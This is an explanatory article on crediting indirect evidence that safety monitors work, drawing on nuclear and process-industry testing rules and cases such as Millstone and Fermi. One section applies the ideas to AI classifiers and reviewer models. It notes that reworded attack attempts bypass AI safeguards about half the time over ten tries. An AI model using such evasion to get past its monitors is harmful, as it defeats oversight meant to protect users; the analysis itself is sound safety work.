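# Indirect evidence that safety monitors work

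## What is indirect evidence that a safety monitor works?

A safety monitor is equipment or software that must detect a dangerous condition and trigger an alarm, a block or a shutdown. Examples include a pressure switch that shuts down a chemical reactor and a program that blocks requests to an AI system for help with a weapon. A demand is an occasion on which the monitor has to respond. Demands are rare for many important monitors, and a plant may operate for its whole life without one.

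A direct test of a monitor creates the dangerous condition, or a close imitation of it, and checks whether the monitor responds as it should. All other evidence is indirect, including a test of a connected function, a real event that the monitor handled, a long service record, or the behaviour of a similar system. Accepting such evidence in place of a direct test is called giving it credit. Engineers do this routinely, and regulators have written rules for when they may. The credited evidence often becomes part of a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

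### Failures that nobody notices

When a safety monitor breaks, usually nothing visibly changes, because a working monitor with nothing to report looks the same. *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance for inspectors from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), distinguishes safe failures from dangerous ones. A safe failure may cause a spurious trip, which stops production unnecessarily but draws attention. A dangerous failure may keep the monitor from operating when it has to. If the equipment's own diagnostics do not reveal a dangerous failure, it is called undetected, and it remains until a test or a situation that requires the monitor to act exposes it.

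A functional test is a planned test that exercises the safety function to reveal any undetected failures since the previous test, so that the plant can repair them. The chemical industry calls it a proof test and the nuclear industry a surveillance. Staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wrote in the Federal Register (2001) that most surveillances are meant to ensure that standby safety systems will work when needed in an accident.

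How much protection this gives depends on how often things break and how long they stay broken. Suppose that undetected failures occur at a constant rate λ, and that a test at time zero found the monitor in order. The chance that it has failed by time t is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt as long as λt is small. The next test comes at time T, and a demand may arrive at any moment before it. The figure that matters is therefore the average over the interval, the probability of failure on demand (PFD):

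PFD ≈ (1/T) × ∫₀ᵀ λt dt = λT/2

For example, a monitor with λ = 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour has one dangerous failure in 200,000 hours, or about 23 years. With a yearly test, T is 8,760 hours, λT is 0.0438, and the PFD is about 0.022, so the monitor would fail to respond to roughly one demand in 46. (Without the approximation, the average is 0.0216.) The risk rises over the year, from close to zero on the day after the test to about 4.3% on the day before the next one.

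HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* uses the same formula, but only when repairs are quick compared with the test interval and demands are infrequent. Demands must come no more than once a year and no more than twice as often as the tests. The limit on demands is there because a test should reveal a failure before a real demand does. HSE's rule of thumb is that the demand rate multiplied by the test interval should be far below one.

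A further assumption is that the test reveals every kind of undetected failure, which is often false. Test coverage is the share of undetected failures, by rate, that a test or event would reveal. HSE gives the example of a hypothetical valve that fails dangerously 0.016 times a year and is fully tested only when the plant shuts down every four years, so its PFD is 0.032. If operators also move the valve partway every three months, the PFD drops to 0.015. This partial test reveals a stuck valve or a faulty solenoid, which account for 0.009 of the 0.016 failures a year, so its coverage is about 56%. Moving the valve every hour would hardly lower the PFD further, because the failures that the partial test cannot reveal contribute 0.014.

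### Why engineers avoid the direct test

Testing everything completely and often would help keep the PFD down, but HSE lists reasons why plants do not. Some tests would destroy the component. For example, nobody can prove that a canister of explosion-suppressing powder works and then put it back. Other tests cannot be done in the usual way while the process is running, or would expose workers to high pressure or toxic material. Some failure modes have no direct test.

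Even when a safety system can be tested directly, the test may do harm. Davis (2000), in *Forwarding of TSTFs*, sent the NRC an industry proposal that lists the harms of testing in a nuclear plant: downtime of the safety equipment, wear, mistakes in resetting valves and switches, radiation exposure of staff, and disturbances to the plant. If the reactor has to shut down for the test, the shutdown brings its own risk. The industry was arguing for more freedom to delay tests, so it had an interest in this list, but the NRC accepts part of it. The NRC notes in its inspection manual, *Operability Determinations* (2019), that some surveillance tests leave the equipment unable to do its job during the test.

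According to the same manual, the NRC prefers that plants test equipment in the configuration in which it would have to act. Where this would create unjustifiable safety concerns, plants may test it in another configuration, with pass marks that extrapolate from the test to the real conditions. So even an official functional test, which counts as direct evidence, can involve an inference about operating conditions (the mix of situations a system meets and how often each occurs). The difference between direct and indirect evidence is therefore one of degree.

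### The relay contact that missed its test

The NRC publishes model operating rules for each main type of reactor and explains them in a companion volume, the Bases. One rule, Surveillance Requirement 3.0.3 (SR 3.0.3), applies when a plant's staff discover that they have missed a required test. They may run the test late and delay declaring the equipment inoperable, but only if they have a reasonable expectation that the equipment works and will pass. In the 2021 revision of its Bases, the NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications General Electric BWR/4 Plants* illustrates what could support this expectation with the example of a relay contact, a small switch that an electromagnet opens and closes to pass a signal along a circuit.

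The contact has missed its test. Four facts could speak for it:

- It passed the same test on earlier occasions.
- The adjacent contacts, physically connected to it, went through the test.
- Another required test exercised this contact.
- It has operated successfully in the past.

The NRC does not rank the four kinds of evidence, but each supports a different conclusion. Earlier passes show that the contact worked on a certain date, though it may have failed since. Testing the neighbouring contacts makes it less likely that the whole group has a common cause failure, which is one cause, such as a dead coil or corrosion throughout the cabinet, that disables several parts together. The one untested contact could still have a burnt surface. A different test that made this contact open and close is nearly as good as the missing test, provided that somebody would have noticed if the contact had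 stuck. The same condition applies to successful operation, and how much a service record proves also depends on what one assumed beforehand. Conservative Bayesian inference, a method for dealing with that problem, requires only a few prior beliefs and gives the lowest confidence consistent with them and the data.

Then the NRC closes off a tempting shortcut. The performance of merely similar equipment is not enough. This can look too strict, since a thousand identical contacts in other plants would give an excellent estimate of λ, and a low λ is surely good news about this contact too. But whoever set the test interval had already relied on a low λ. If the same fact could also excuse a missed test, it would excuse every missed test of every reliable component, and the interval would mean nothing. What the plant needs to know is whether this particular contact has failed since anyone last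 looked, and damage from a careless repair last spring will not show up in somebody else's cabinet. (Calculations that do carry evidence across similar systems exist, with conditions of their own.)

The NRC is more lenient about evidence from similar equipment on a related question, which may be an inconsistency. Its inspection manual covers the case where a plant learns that a hidden part has failed elsewhere and is unsure about its own. The plant should look first for direct signs and then for indirect ones. If neither is available, it may compare its equipment's running hours, cycles, maintenance and failure history with those of similar units. This comparison is a last resort for a plant whose tests are up to date. It helps the plant decide whether the failure elsewhere is a serious concern, but it can't replace a test that the plant still has to do.

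The amount of evidence needed also grows with the time since the last test. According to NRC, a review of the test history and the equipment's performance may be enough after a recent test. After a long gap, or when nobody has ever run the test, the plant needs a rigorous evaluation based on objective evidence that gives a high degree of confidence and is written down so that a knowledgeable person can follow it. The arithmetic above supports this: for the monitor with λ = 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, the chance of a hidden failure is about 4% one year after a successful test, 8% after two years and 35% after ten. With no test on record, there is no known working date to count from, and the equipment may never have worked.

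### Three strengths of credit

"The evidence was good enough" can mean quite different things, depending on what the evidence was supposed to excuse.

The weakest kind of credit is credit for waiting, as in the relay-contact example. The evidence justifies running the plant until the late test is done, but operators must still do the test at the first reasonable opportunity. If the contact fails the test, it is inoperable from that moment. The evidence does not restart the test interval, and the chance of a hidden failure keeps rising until the test is done.

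A stronger form of credit counts the evidence as one performance of the functional test, so the next test is due a full interval later. The NRC allows this for an unplanned event that meets all the requirements of the test, including its pass criteria. The evidence has to meet a higher standard than it would to justify waiting, because no test follows soon afterwards to catch a mistake.

Credit that replaces the test is the strongest kind and the hardest to justify. The plant permanently stops the functional test and relies on other evidence instead. If that evidence cannot reveal failures, T in the formula becomes the remaining life of the equipment. Over 30 years the example monitor would then have an average PFD of about 44% (λT is too large here for the shortcut λT/2). Replacement can only work if the other evidence keeps arriving, at known intervals and with known coverage, so that it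 serves the same purpose as a test. In US nuclear plants the required tests are part of the licence, and reducing them means changing the rules. The NRC took a step towards reducing them with *Line-Item Technical Specifications Improvements to Reduce Surveillance Requirements for Testing* (1993), after a comprehensive examination of the tests it required during power operation.

A plant could try to move quietly from the weakest credit to the strongest by missing the test each time and finding good reasons to wait. To prevent this, the NRC states in its Bases that plants may not use the delay repeatedly to extend test intervals.

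### How the missed-test rule came about

Before 1987, the standard rules for nuclear plants led to needless shutdowns. A plant that had missed a test had to treat the equipment as broken, and it could be required to shut down before it had time to run the test. NRC's *Sections 3.0 and 4.0 of the Standard Technical Specifications* (1987), a letter to all operators of light-water reactors, called this overly conservative because the vast majority of tests show that the equipment works. It allowed plants 24 hours to run a missed test.

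The premise is true but proves less than it seems to. The example monitor would pass about 96 of every 100 yearly tests and still miss one demand in 46, which may be far too many. A better defence of the 24-hour limit is that one more day adds only 0.00012 to the chance that the example monitor has failed, compared with the 0.04 that had already built up over the year.

In September 2000 the industry asked for a much longer delay of 24 hours or one full test interval, whichever was longer, with a risk evaluation for anything beyond 24 hours. For a yearly test, a delay of a full interval could double the chance of a hidden failure, so the industry could no longer argue that the delay was too short to matter. Davis instead forwarded data from an industry search of 11,393 event reports from 1995 to 1998, which found 170 about missed tests. In twelve of those cases the equipment failed once the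 plant ran the test. Nobody had ever performed those twelve tests on that equipment before, and the failures were caused by design errors, gaps in procedures or long-term neglect of maintenance. The search found no case where a plant missed a test it normally performed and the equipment then failed that test.

This is decent evidence for regular tests that are repeated late, though it comes from the party that wanted the change, and the figure of 170 includes first-ever tests as well as regular ones. For first-ever tests, it is evidence of problems. In its 2001 notice, the NRC staff supported the longer delay and added that plants must manage the extra risk as well as evaluate it. The staff also conceded that the original 24-hour delay was based on engineering judgement, because there were no tools to work out a delay case by case.

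The next revision moved the rule towards the group that had produced the twelve failures. *Summary of October 16, 2012, Public Meeting* (Honcharik, 2013) records an industry proposal to clarify when SR 3.0.3 applies and what the NRC expects after a long gap in testing. According to the NRC's 2019 inspection manual, plants that have adopted the resulting change may, in certain circumstances, use the delay even for a test that nobody has ever run. The industry's own data indicate that this is the risky case, and the required rigorous evaluation has to compensate for that risk.

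### The same words for AI monitors

Developers of AI systems also run safety monitors and have to show that they work. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) list four places where monitoring can apply: the hardware, the prompts that go into a model, its internal computations and its outputs. They add that these methods have substantial limitations and that there are important gaps in the evidence on how well safeguards work in the real world.

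Two kinds of AI monitor matter most here. A classifier is a model that labels text as harmless or dangerous, and developers use it to check an AI system's inputs, outputs or both. A reviewer, often a second language model, reads what an AI agent does (the commands it runs, the files it changes) or the reasoning it writes before acting. It can then raise an alarm or block the action.

| Term | Relay or valve | AI monitor |
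|---|---|---|
| Demand | A dangerous condition in the plant | An act of misuse by a user, or of misbehaviour by the AI system |
| Undetected failure | A hidden fault, such as a stuck contact | A miss: the monitor lets a dangerous case through and nobody notices |
| Functional test | A proof test or surveillance | A planted case, an artificial example of the dangerous behaviour |
| PFD | About λT/2 | One minus recall, where recall is the share of real dangerous cases that the monitor flags |
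| Test coverage | The share of hidden faults that the test reveals | The share of the monitor's blind spots that the planted cases reveal |

The last two rows differ in a way the table doesn't show. A stuck contact stays stuck on every demand until somebody repairs it, so a single test can reveal a lot about its condition. A classifier can catch one wording of a request and miss the next on the same day, with nothing broken. Because its misses depend on the input, there is no clear moment of failure to count from, and λT/2 does not apply. The formula still applies to some of the machinery around the classifier, such as a logging service that stops without anyone noticing. Passing a test with a planted case shows that the monitor catches cases like that one. How much this shows about real cases depends on how closely the planted cases resemble them.

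Pressure surges reach a valve by chance, but a person who wants to get past a classifier can reword a failed request and try again. Bengio and colleagues report that sophisticated attackers who get ten attempts can still bypass the safeguards of AI models about half the time. If the attempts were independent, that would be a success rate of about 7% per attempt. A valve that failed on 7% of demands might be tolerable if a demand came once every few decades, but a classifier with the same failure rate gives little protection against somebody who can try ten times in an afternoon.

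## When does testing one function show that another works?

Different functions of a plant often share parts. A circuit card may pass the same pressure signal to a display in the control room and to the logic that shuts the reactor down, so a sensible reading on the display is some evidence that the card works. A plant can rely on such evidence only if every fault that would disable the untested function would also show up in the test the plant does run.

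Testing one function can fully replace testing another only if the test would reveal every fault that would disable the untested function. If it would reveal only some of those faults, its coverage is below 100%. Shared parts don't guarantee full coverage, because a part can fail in a way that matters to one function but not the other. For example, an amplifier that lags by half a second still gives operators a correct reading, but it delays every shutdown by half a second.

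### Tests that overlap

A channel is the path from a sensor, through the electronics, to the equipment it controls. Engineers usually test it in segments. *On-Line Monitoring for Improving Performance of Nuclear Power Plants* (2008), a guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), describes the typical monthly or quarterly test in a running plant. Technicians disconnect the sensor, feed an artificial signal into the rest of the channel and check that the channel trips at its setpoint, the value at which it has to act. They calibrate the sensor separately, when the reactor stops for refuelling. The IAEA mentions some doubt about whether this makes sense, since the frequent test leaves out the sensor, which sits in the harshest part of the plant and is the component most likely to cause trouble.

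Testing a channel in segments covers the whole channel only if every part, including each wire between two segments, is in at least one test. The obvious precaution is to overlap neighbouring tests, so that each starts at a point the previous one covered.

For years, American nuclear plants relied on tests that missed parts of their safety circuits. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Testing of Safety-Related Logic Circuits* (Generic Letter 96-01, 1996) went to all holders of reactor licences and followed six notices on the problem since 1988. Its main example is Fermi 2, a reactor in Michigan. In July 1994, the plant's staff noticed a gap in the tests of the circuit that starts the residual heat removal pumps, which cool the core after shutdown. One procedure tested the circuit's electrical side and another tested its instrument side, but neither tested the conductors that join them.

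The staff kept looking until November and found more gaps, some of which had nothing to do with missing wires. Several signal paths could start an emergency diesel generator, but the plant didn't test them separately. Any one working path starts the diesel, so a successful start doesn't show that the other paths work. The test of the emergency cooling water had the same problem because it didn't distinguish between the two signals that could turn the water on. A breaker was supposed to stay open when its supply voltage was too low, but the procedures never checked that it would. Some pass criteria allowed performance outside the limits in the plant's licence.

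To fix these gaps, the Fermi plant started making drawings that show where the electrical tests overlap, and it trained the people who write and review procedures. These remedies suggest that the gaps arose because the writers had worked from one procedure to the next without comparing them all with the circuit diagram. The NRC asked every plant to make that comparison, including parallel paths, interlocks, bypasses and circuits that block an action. It estimated that the paperwork would take an average of 2,000 hours per response. It also told plants not to rely on routine tests after modifying a circuit, because a test written for the old circuit may not check the new part.

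In most cases, the circuits that had been incompletely tested worked once somebody tested them properly. The NRC thought the tests had probably left out only very small portions of the circuits, and it knew of no event in which a gap had made a safety system unavailable. But anyone who relied on the incomplete tests could not have known this beforehand. The NRC acted mainly because failure of the reactor protection system is the main contributor to many calculated routes to core damage, and a fault in an untested part could go unnoticed for a long time.

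### The Millstone case: does a correct setpoint show that a card is fast enough?

In June 2000 the operator of Millstone Unit 3, a reactor in Connecticut, asked the NRC for permission to stop measuring how quickly much of its protection system responds. The plant's accident analyses assume that protective action starts within a certain time. The operator would continue its calibrations and channel tests, which show that a channel trips and that it does so at the right value. It proposed to use these as evidence of speed too, permanently replacing the response-time measurements.

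This appears to fail the condition. According to the IAEA, accuracy and response time are "largely independent", which is why plants check them with separate procedures. The plant therefore needed a reason to believe that no fault in its particular equipment could cause a dangerous delay while leaving everything else looking normal. It got this from a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers list a device's components, how each can fail, and what each failure would do. An owners' group of plants with Westinghouse equipment had carried out an FMEA for the standard circuit cards. The NRC had approved it in 1998, provided that each plant confirmed that the analysis applied to the versions of the cards it had installed.

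Millstone had two types of card that the analysis did not cover. In *Response to a Request for Additional Information*, Necci (2000), a vice president at Millstone, explained to the NRC how the plant had dealt with them. One was a newer version of a card in the analysis, so engineers compared the two circuit diagrams and found no change that could affect the card's speed. The other card monitors the speed of the reactor coolant pumps. The manufacturer had supplied it specifically for Millstone, and nobody had analysed it.

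The pump-speed card is essentially a countdown timer. As the pump shaft turns, a sensor sends pulses, and each pulse restarts the countdown. When the pump slows down, the pulses come further apart. If the countdown reaches zero before the next pulse arrives, the card sends a trip signal to the shutdown logic.

In this design, the length of the countdown determines both the pump speed at which the card trips and the time the card takes to respond. If an ageing component makes the countdown 10% longer, the card responds 10% later, but it also trips at a pump speed about 9% lower, which a calibration test would show. A smaller drift might go unnoticed within the calibration tolerance, but the added delay would be equally small. Necci stated that no component failure or degradation could slow the card without shifting its setpoint. Calibration would therefore reveal every fault that matters for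 this card's response time.

The plant's old measurements fit this account reasonably well. Given the setpoint, engineers expected a response time of about 27 milliseconds (ms). The latest tests had shown 40 to 52 ms, but these figures included the delay from an input relay, typically about 10 ms, and up to about 15 ms that the plant attributed to the test equipment. Adding both delays to the expected 27 ms gives about 52 ms, the top of the measured range.

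The argument is convincing because the card is simple, but it depends on a claim about every component, and Necci's letter gives the conclusion without a component-by-component list. A slow part after the timer, such as an ageing output stage, would delay the trip signal without changing the countdown. If the card had such a part, the argument would fail, and repeated successful calibrations would not reveal the delay.

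### A number for the sensors

The pressure sensors were harder because their speed is not linked to their accuracy in this way. The plant proposed to give each type of sensor an allocated response time, a fixed figure used in place of a measurement, and add it to the figures for the electronics. The owners' group had no figure for Millstone's models, so the plant derived its own from tests between 1996 and 1998.

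For the sensors that measure pressure in the containment building, the tests showed 62 to 90 ms. The engineers disregarded one reading of 44 ms as inconsistent with the others. Discarding a fast reading is less worrying because they based the figure on the slowest one, but an odd reading can mean that something was wrong with the test. They originally allocated 120 ms, then raised the figure to 150 ms after the NRC's questions prompted a review.

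Millstone didn't use the usual statistical method, partly because it had few measurements of each kind of sensor. That method takes the mean of the measurements and adds k standard deviations, where k depends on the size of the sample. For a normal distribution, being 95% confident of covering 95% of all sensors requires a k of about 2.9 with ten measurements and about 7.7 with three. Millstone's samples were very small because it tested each sensor only once every three or four refuellings and had recently changed both its test method and some of its sensors. In some cases the large k produced allocations above the manufacturer's own limit. Some of the samples also failed a test for normality, because the readings clumped around one or two values.

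The plant instead adopted what Necci called a "more subjective approach". It took the slowest reading, added about 50%, and capped the result at the manufacturer's specification. The slowest reading for the containment sensors was 90 ms, so the rule gives about 135 ms, which is more than the original 120 ms but less than the revised 150 ms. For the coolant flow sensors, the slowest reading was 152 ms and the cap was 200 ms, which left a margin of only 32%.

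Necci's own explanation of the units reveals a flaw in the cap. The manufacturer specifies the time a sensor takes to complete 63% of a change, whereas the plant measures the time to 50%. If a sensor behaves as a simple lag, the second figure is 0.693 times the first, so the manufacturer's 200 ms corresponds to about 139 ms on the plant's scale. The 150 ms allocation would therefore accept a replacement sensor slightly slower than the manufacturer allows. This probably doesn't matter for reactor safety, because the accident analyses have room for much slower sensors, but it matters for the allocation's other purpose of keeping the plant from installing a defective spare.

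### What the NRC accepted

The NRC approved the request on 3 November 2000. *Millstone Nuclear Power Station, Unit No. 3* (Nerses, 2000) contains the amended licence and the staff's reasons. The licence had required the plant to demonstrate response times by testing, and the amendment replaced "demonstrated" and "tested" with "verified". The plant may now add up allocated times for the approved components and measure only the rest of the channel. For one containment pressure function, the allocated times are 150 ms for the sensor, 85 ms for the signal electronics and input relay, and 135 ms for the logic and its relays, a total of 370 ms.

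An allocated response time doesn't show whether a sensor has slowed since it was last measured, so the approval depends heavily on its conditions. The plant must measure a pressure sensor's response time before putting it into service, and again after any maintenance that could affect it. It must also monitor its sensors for drift, because this manufacturer's models had a history of leaking their internal oil, which the IAEA lists among the causes of slow response. The plant said the relevant channels had no sensors that could be slowed by two other known causes, damage to a thin fluid-filled tube and accidental changes to an adjustable damping control. All other types of sensor still need a response time test. That restriction looks sensible, because the IAEA reports that temperature sensors have doubled their response time within a single fuel cycle.

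A blockage in the sensing line, the tube that brings the pressure to the sensor, is a known cause of delay that the conditions don't include. The IAEA considers such blockages a bigger problem than slowness in the sensor itself, and reports that they can make the response ten times slower. A steady calibration pressure applied at the sensor would not reveal a blocked line. The response time test that Millstone gave up would probably have missed it too, because the standard version also applies its pressure at the sensor. The plant's earlier method, which analyses the natural fluctuations in the signal of a working sensor, can reveal such blockages. It is therefore worth checking which faults the original test could detect before judging a substitute by what it would miss.

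### Moving a valve partway

Another test rarely covers a function's faults as fully as it does for the pump-speed card. Usually it detects only some of them, so it can reduce the risk but cannot replace the full test. The standard example is the partway valve movement from the first section, which operators call a partial-stroke test.

To calculate the benefit, divide the undetected failures into two groups. The partial test reveals a share θ of them, by rate, and the plant runs it at a short interval T₁. The remaining share, 1 − θ, stays hidden until the full test at the longer interval T₂. Each group contributes half its failure rate times its interval, and as long as the numbers are small they add up:

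PFD ≈ θλT₁/2 + (1 − θ)λT₂/2

Take the monitor from the first section, with λ = 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and a PFD of 0.022 under yearly tests alone. A monthly partial test has T₁ = 730 hours:

| Partial test | Coverage θ | Revealed by partial test | Left for yearly test | PFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| Monthly | 0.4 | 0.0007 | 0.0131 | 0.014 |
| Monthly | 0.7 | 0.0013 | 0.0066 | 0.008 |
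| Weekly | 0.7 | 0.0003 | 0.0066 | 0.007 |

As with the valve in the first section, more frequent partial tests gain little. Raising the coverage from 0.4 to 0.7 gains much more, but a plant can't raise it by putting more effort into the same test. The coverage depends on how the valve fails, and someone has to estimate it.

Failures that nobody has identified can dominate that estimate. In its illustrative valve example, HSE assumes that 0.006 of the 0.016 dangerous failures a year are of unknown kinds and that the partial test would reveal none of them, which gives the PFD of 0.015 mentioned earlier. If an optimistic engineer assumed that the test would reveal them all, the same formula would give about 0.004. That change in assumption alone would cut the calculated risk by almost three quarters.

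The formula also assumes that the full test finds every failure. Suppose it misses 5% of failures and the valve stays in service for 20 years without replacement. The missed failures alone would contribute about 0.022 to the average PFD, as much as all failures do under a perfect yearly test. This small gap in coverage would nearly double the average PFD, which is a good reason to take the missing wires at Fermi seriously.

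### Comparing sensors with each other

Important measurements in a nuclear plant usually come from several redundant sensors. If four sensors measure the same pressure and only three agree, the fourth is probably wrong. On-line monitoring uses a computer to make this comparison continuously, and plant operators would like to use it to decide which sensors need calibration.

There is a strong cost argument for this. In the failure records that the IAEA cites, fewer than 10% of pressure sensors drifted out of tolerance in a fuel cycle, so most calibrations only confirm that a sensor is still within tolerance. (The records include only significant failures, so the true share is a little higher.) *On-Line Monitoring of Instrument Channel Performance* (Davis 1998), a report for the power industry's research institute EPRI, adds that scheduled calibration can itself leave instruments miscalibrated.

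The method's weakness is drift that the sensors share. In its simplest form, the method compares each sensor with the average of the group. If one of four sensors drifts upwards by an amount d, the average rises by d/4, and the bad sensor differs from it by 3d/4. If all four drift by d, the average also rises by d and every difference remains zero. If three drift by d and one stays correct, the correct one differs from the average by 3d/4 and appears faulty. The comparison therefore reveals faults in individual sensors but misses a common cause failure that moves them together. The IAEA wants some confidence that a type of sensor has no systematic drift before a plant extends its calibration interval, and it cites studies finding that most modern sensors have none.

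Comparing sensors during normal operation also tests them only at roughly the normal pressure, while the monitor has to trip at a very different one. A sensor can be accurate at normal pressure and still fail to reach the trip value. The analysis for Sizewell B, a British reactor that introduced on-line monitoring, identified this as the fault that only calibration would reveal. The plant planned to calibrate one of its four safety trains every two years, so each sensor would be calibrated every eight years instead of every two. On average, such a fault would then stay hidden for about four years instead of one. According to the IAEA, a plant would have to show either that this fault is sufficiently improbable or that it has another way to find it.

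Calibrating the trains one at a time also helps detect shared drift. If all four sensors have drifted together, the freshly calibrated one will give a different reading from the other three, and the engineers will catch the drift if they trust that reading over the majority.

Sizewell B kept its response time tests at every refuelling, while Millstone stopped its own. Their evidence differed, since Sizewell B wanted to use comparisons of slow-moving readings, which can't show much about speed, whereas Millstone had an analysis of how its components fail. Still, their different decisions show that engineers had not settled whether a sensor's speed needs to be measured regularly.

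### Equipment that tests itself

Digital protection systems can run checks on themselves all the time. In the formula for partial tests, this makes T₁ almost zero, and the first term disappears:

PFD ≈ (1 − θ)λT₂/2

If the self-checks reveal 90% of dangerous failures and the plant repairs these promptly, the PFD falls to a tenth of its former value. Alternatively, the plant could keep the old PFD and run full tests a tenth as often. The result is very sensitive to θ, however. If the true coverage is 80%, a plant that tests a tenth as often has twice the PFD its operators expect.

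*Technical Specification Surveillance Interval Extension Using Self-Diagnostics* (Muhlheim, Coles and colleagues, 2023), a study for the US Department of Energy, describes three ways to use the self-checks. The most cautious is to justify a longer test interval without them and then use them to monitor the equipment during that interval. A plant can also include them in the risk calculation, which lowers the calculated risk from failures that staff can detect, diagnose and repair in time. If neither approach works, the plant can split a test procedure that covers many functions and lengthen the interval only for the functions of most interest. Under current practice, a plant can at most double an interval in one step and then has to collect more data.

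Muhlheim and colleagues say that self-checks cannot replace all of the existing tests. In a reactor protection system, operators compare the channels, technicians test and calibrate the electronics, and further tests cover the voting logic and the breakers that cut power to the control rods. A processor can check its own memory thousands of times a day, but this does not test whether a breaker will open. The self-check itself can also stop working, and nobody will notice unless another device monitors it for a regular signal.

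### When one step cannot succeed without another

Some procedures for testing one function also give evidence about a second, because they include a step that would fail if the second didn't work. This may be the most convincing kind of indirect evidence, since engineers can confirm the link by reading the procedure.

Millstone relied on several such links. The automatic test of its shutdown logic sends 1 ms pulses and compares the outputs with the expected ones. If an output is still wrong after about 0.1 ms, the test fails. The test is meant to check that the logic gives the right answer, but logic that responds too slowly also fails. Testing even the most complex logic function takes fewer than five switch positions, so the plant concluded that any complete function responds in under 0.5 ms. It allocated 1 ms to be safe.

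The relays that start emergency equipment in sequence are a looser example. Nobody at the plant had measured their speed separately, but the equipment had to start in time during tests, which it could do only if the relays had closed. The manufacturer gives about 30 ms for these relays, and the plant allowed 60 ms. A relay that slowed to 90 ms could easily go unnoticed in a start that takes seconds. This is acceptable for safety as long as the total start time stays within its limit, but the test gives little warning that a relay is getting worse.

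A procedural link provides evidence only if a single path can produce the result and if, as with the relay contact in the first section, somebody would notice a failure. At Fermi, a successful diesel start did not show that any particular signal path worked, because another could have started the diesel. If an operator can complete the step by hand when the automatic signal fails, somebody has to record the manual action. The link can also disappear when a plant revises the procedure. The person revising it may add a temporary bypass to save time without knowing that another department relies on that step.

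### Tests that leave the equipment disabled

A test can also cause the failure it was meant to rule out. Technicians have to disconnect, isolate or bypass equipment to run the test, then restore it afterwards. The equipment passes before they finish restoring it, so the result applies to a slightly different state from the one they leave it in.

When the Three Mile Island accident began in 1979, the emergency feedwater pumps started as they should, but two closed valves kept the water from reaching the steam generators. The operators discovered this eight minutes later. Staff had closed the valves two days earlier to test the same system. The presidential commission on the accident considered a failure to reopen them one likely explanation but could not confirm it. It also concluded that the eight-minute delay had little effect on the outcome.

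In December 2005, petrol overflowed from a tank at Buncefield, a fuel depot north of London, and exploded. The tank's gauge had stuck, and an independent high-level switch should have stopped the filling. The switch had a test lever that had to be padlocked in the working position after testing. British investigators found that staff had not fitted the padlock, because they did not understand its purpose, and the switch did not respond.

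This danger is easy to add to the calculation. Suppose that each test has a chance h of leaving the monitor disabled, and that nobody notices before the next test. Then

PFD ≈ λT/2 + h

For the example monitor with h = 0.01, yearly tests give a PFD of about 0.032 and monthly tests about 0.012. More frequent testing can't bring the PFD below 0.01, and every extra test is another opportunity to damage something. Reducing h requires a check after the equipment is back in its working state. The Millstone test sheets that Necci attached to his letter have one box for disconnecting a sensor's wire and another for reconnecting it, each with room for an independent verification.

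Unlike a direct test, comparing the readings of redundant sensors cannot leave one of them disconnected, because it uses the signals they already send. This indirect evidence can also reveal a mistake made during a direct test. If a technician calibrates one of four sensors and forgets to reopen its valve, its reading will stay the same the next time the plant's pressure changes, while the other three readings change.

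## When does a real event count as a test?

Sometimes a safety system has to respond to a real event before its next test is due. If it responds correctly, operators learn something about how it performs under realistic conditions, without an extra interruption to production. The NRC's rule from the first section, that such an event can count as a test if it meets all the test's requirements, applies even to tests that operators normally can't run in the plant's current state. For example, operators would not trip a reactor at full power just to watch the safety equipment respond, but if the reactor trips anyway, they may use the results.

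It is hard to show that a real event met the test's limits for passing. Suppose that a pressure switch must stop a pump at 70 bar, give or take 1 bar, within half a second. One night the pressure jumps from 60 to 90 bar and the pump stops. This shows only that the switch acts somewhere between 60 and 90 bar, which is much less than the test would show. To count the event as a test, the plant needs records of the pressure at which the switch acted and the time until the pump stopped, both precise enough to compare with the limits. It also has to know that the switch stopped the pump, and not an operator or another device. A test procedure is designed to produce these records, but after an unplanned event the plant has only what its instruments happened to store.

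The NRC requires more evidence to count a real event as a passed test than as a failed one. If an event reveals that equipment doesn't meet a requirement, the plant can't treat it as working, however recently it passed its test. An incomplete record may therefore be enough to show that a component has failed but not that it works. This makes sense, because wrongly concluding that a component has failed leads to one extra test, while wrongly concluding that it works can leave a fault hidden for a full test interval.

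### Equipment that works every day

Most nuclear safety systems rarely have to act, but some industrial equipment uses the same parts for routine work and for preventing accidents. A blowout preventer, the stack of valves on top of an oil well, includes a pipe ram, which closes around the drill pipe. Crews use the ram during normal drilling, for example to hang the pipe, and the same ram has to stop the flow if oil or gas surges up the well.

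Manufacturers and oil companies had begun to ask whether the routine uses could count as tests. Jin, Lundteigen and Rausand (2011) found in *Can Functional Tests Be Replaced By Inspection After Demands?* that the question had received little attention and that methods for answering it were lacking. They call the routine uses non-critical demands and the dangerous surges critical demands.

The distinction matters under IEC 61508 and IEC 61511, the international standards for safety systems in general and for the process industry. Engineers who follow them use the probability of failure on demand (PFD) for a system with at most one demand a year, and the rate of dangerous failures per hour for a system with more frequent demands. A pipe ram is used often, but its critical demands are rare. Jin and colleagues therefore propose a medium category that still uses the PFD. For subsea equipment,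 this category might run from one demand a year to one or two a month.

They suggest treating a non-critical demand as a test if a thorough inspection follows it. A correct response confirms that the ram works. If the ram fails, only a routine job is affected, and the crew can repair the fault before a critical demand. The inspection adds little lost production, since the job has already interrupted drilling. However, specialists may have to come at short notice and more often than for planned tests.

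Jin and colleagues do not count critical demands as tests. A critical demand reveals a fault when the ram is already needed, whereas a planned test can reveal it earlier. They cite the Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010 as an example of what such a failure can lead to.

### Why random timing costs a factor of two

Planned tests come at regular intervals, but demands usually don't. Let d be the average rate of non-critical demands, and assume for now that each one reveals every undetected failure. If the demands arrive independently at a constant average rate (a Poisson process), the time since the last one follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/d. The chance that the monitor has failed within that time is then

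PFD = ∫₀^∞ d·e^(−dt) × (1 − e^(−λt)) dt = λ/(λ + d) ≈ λ/d

This is the failure rate times the mean interval between demands, λT. Evenly spaced tests at the same frequency would give half that, λT/2.

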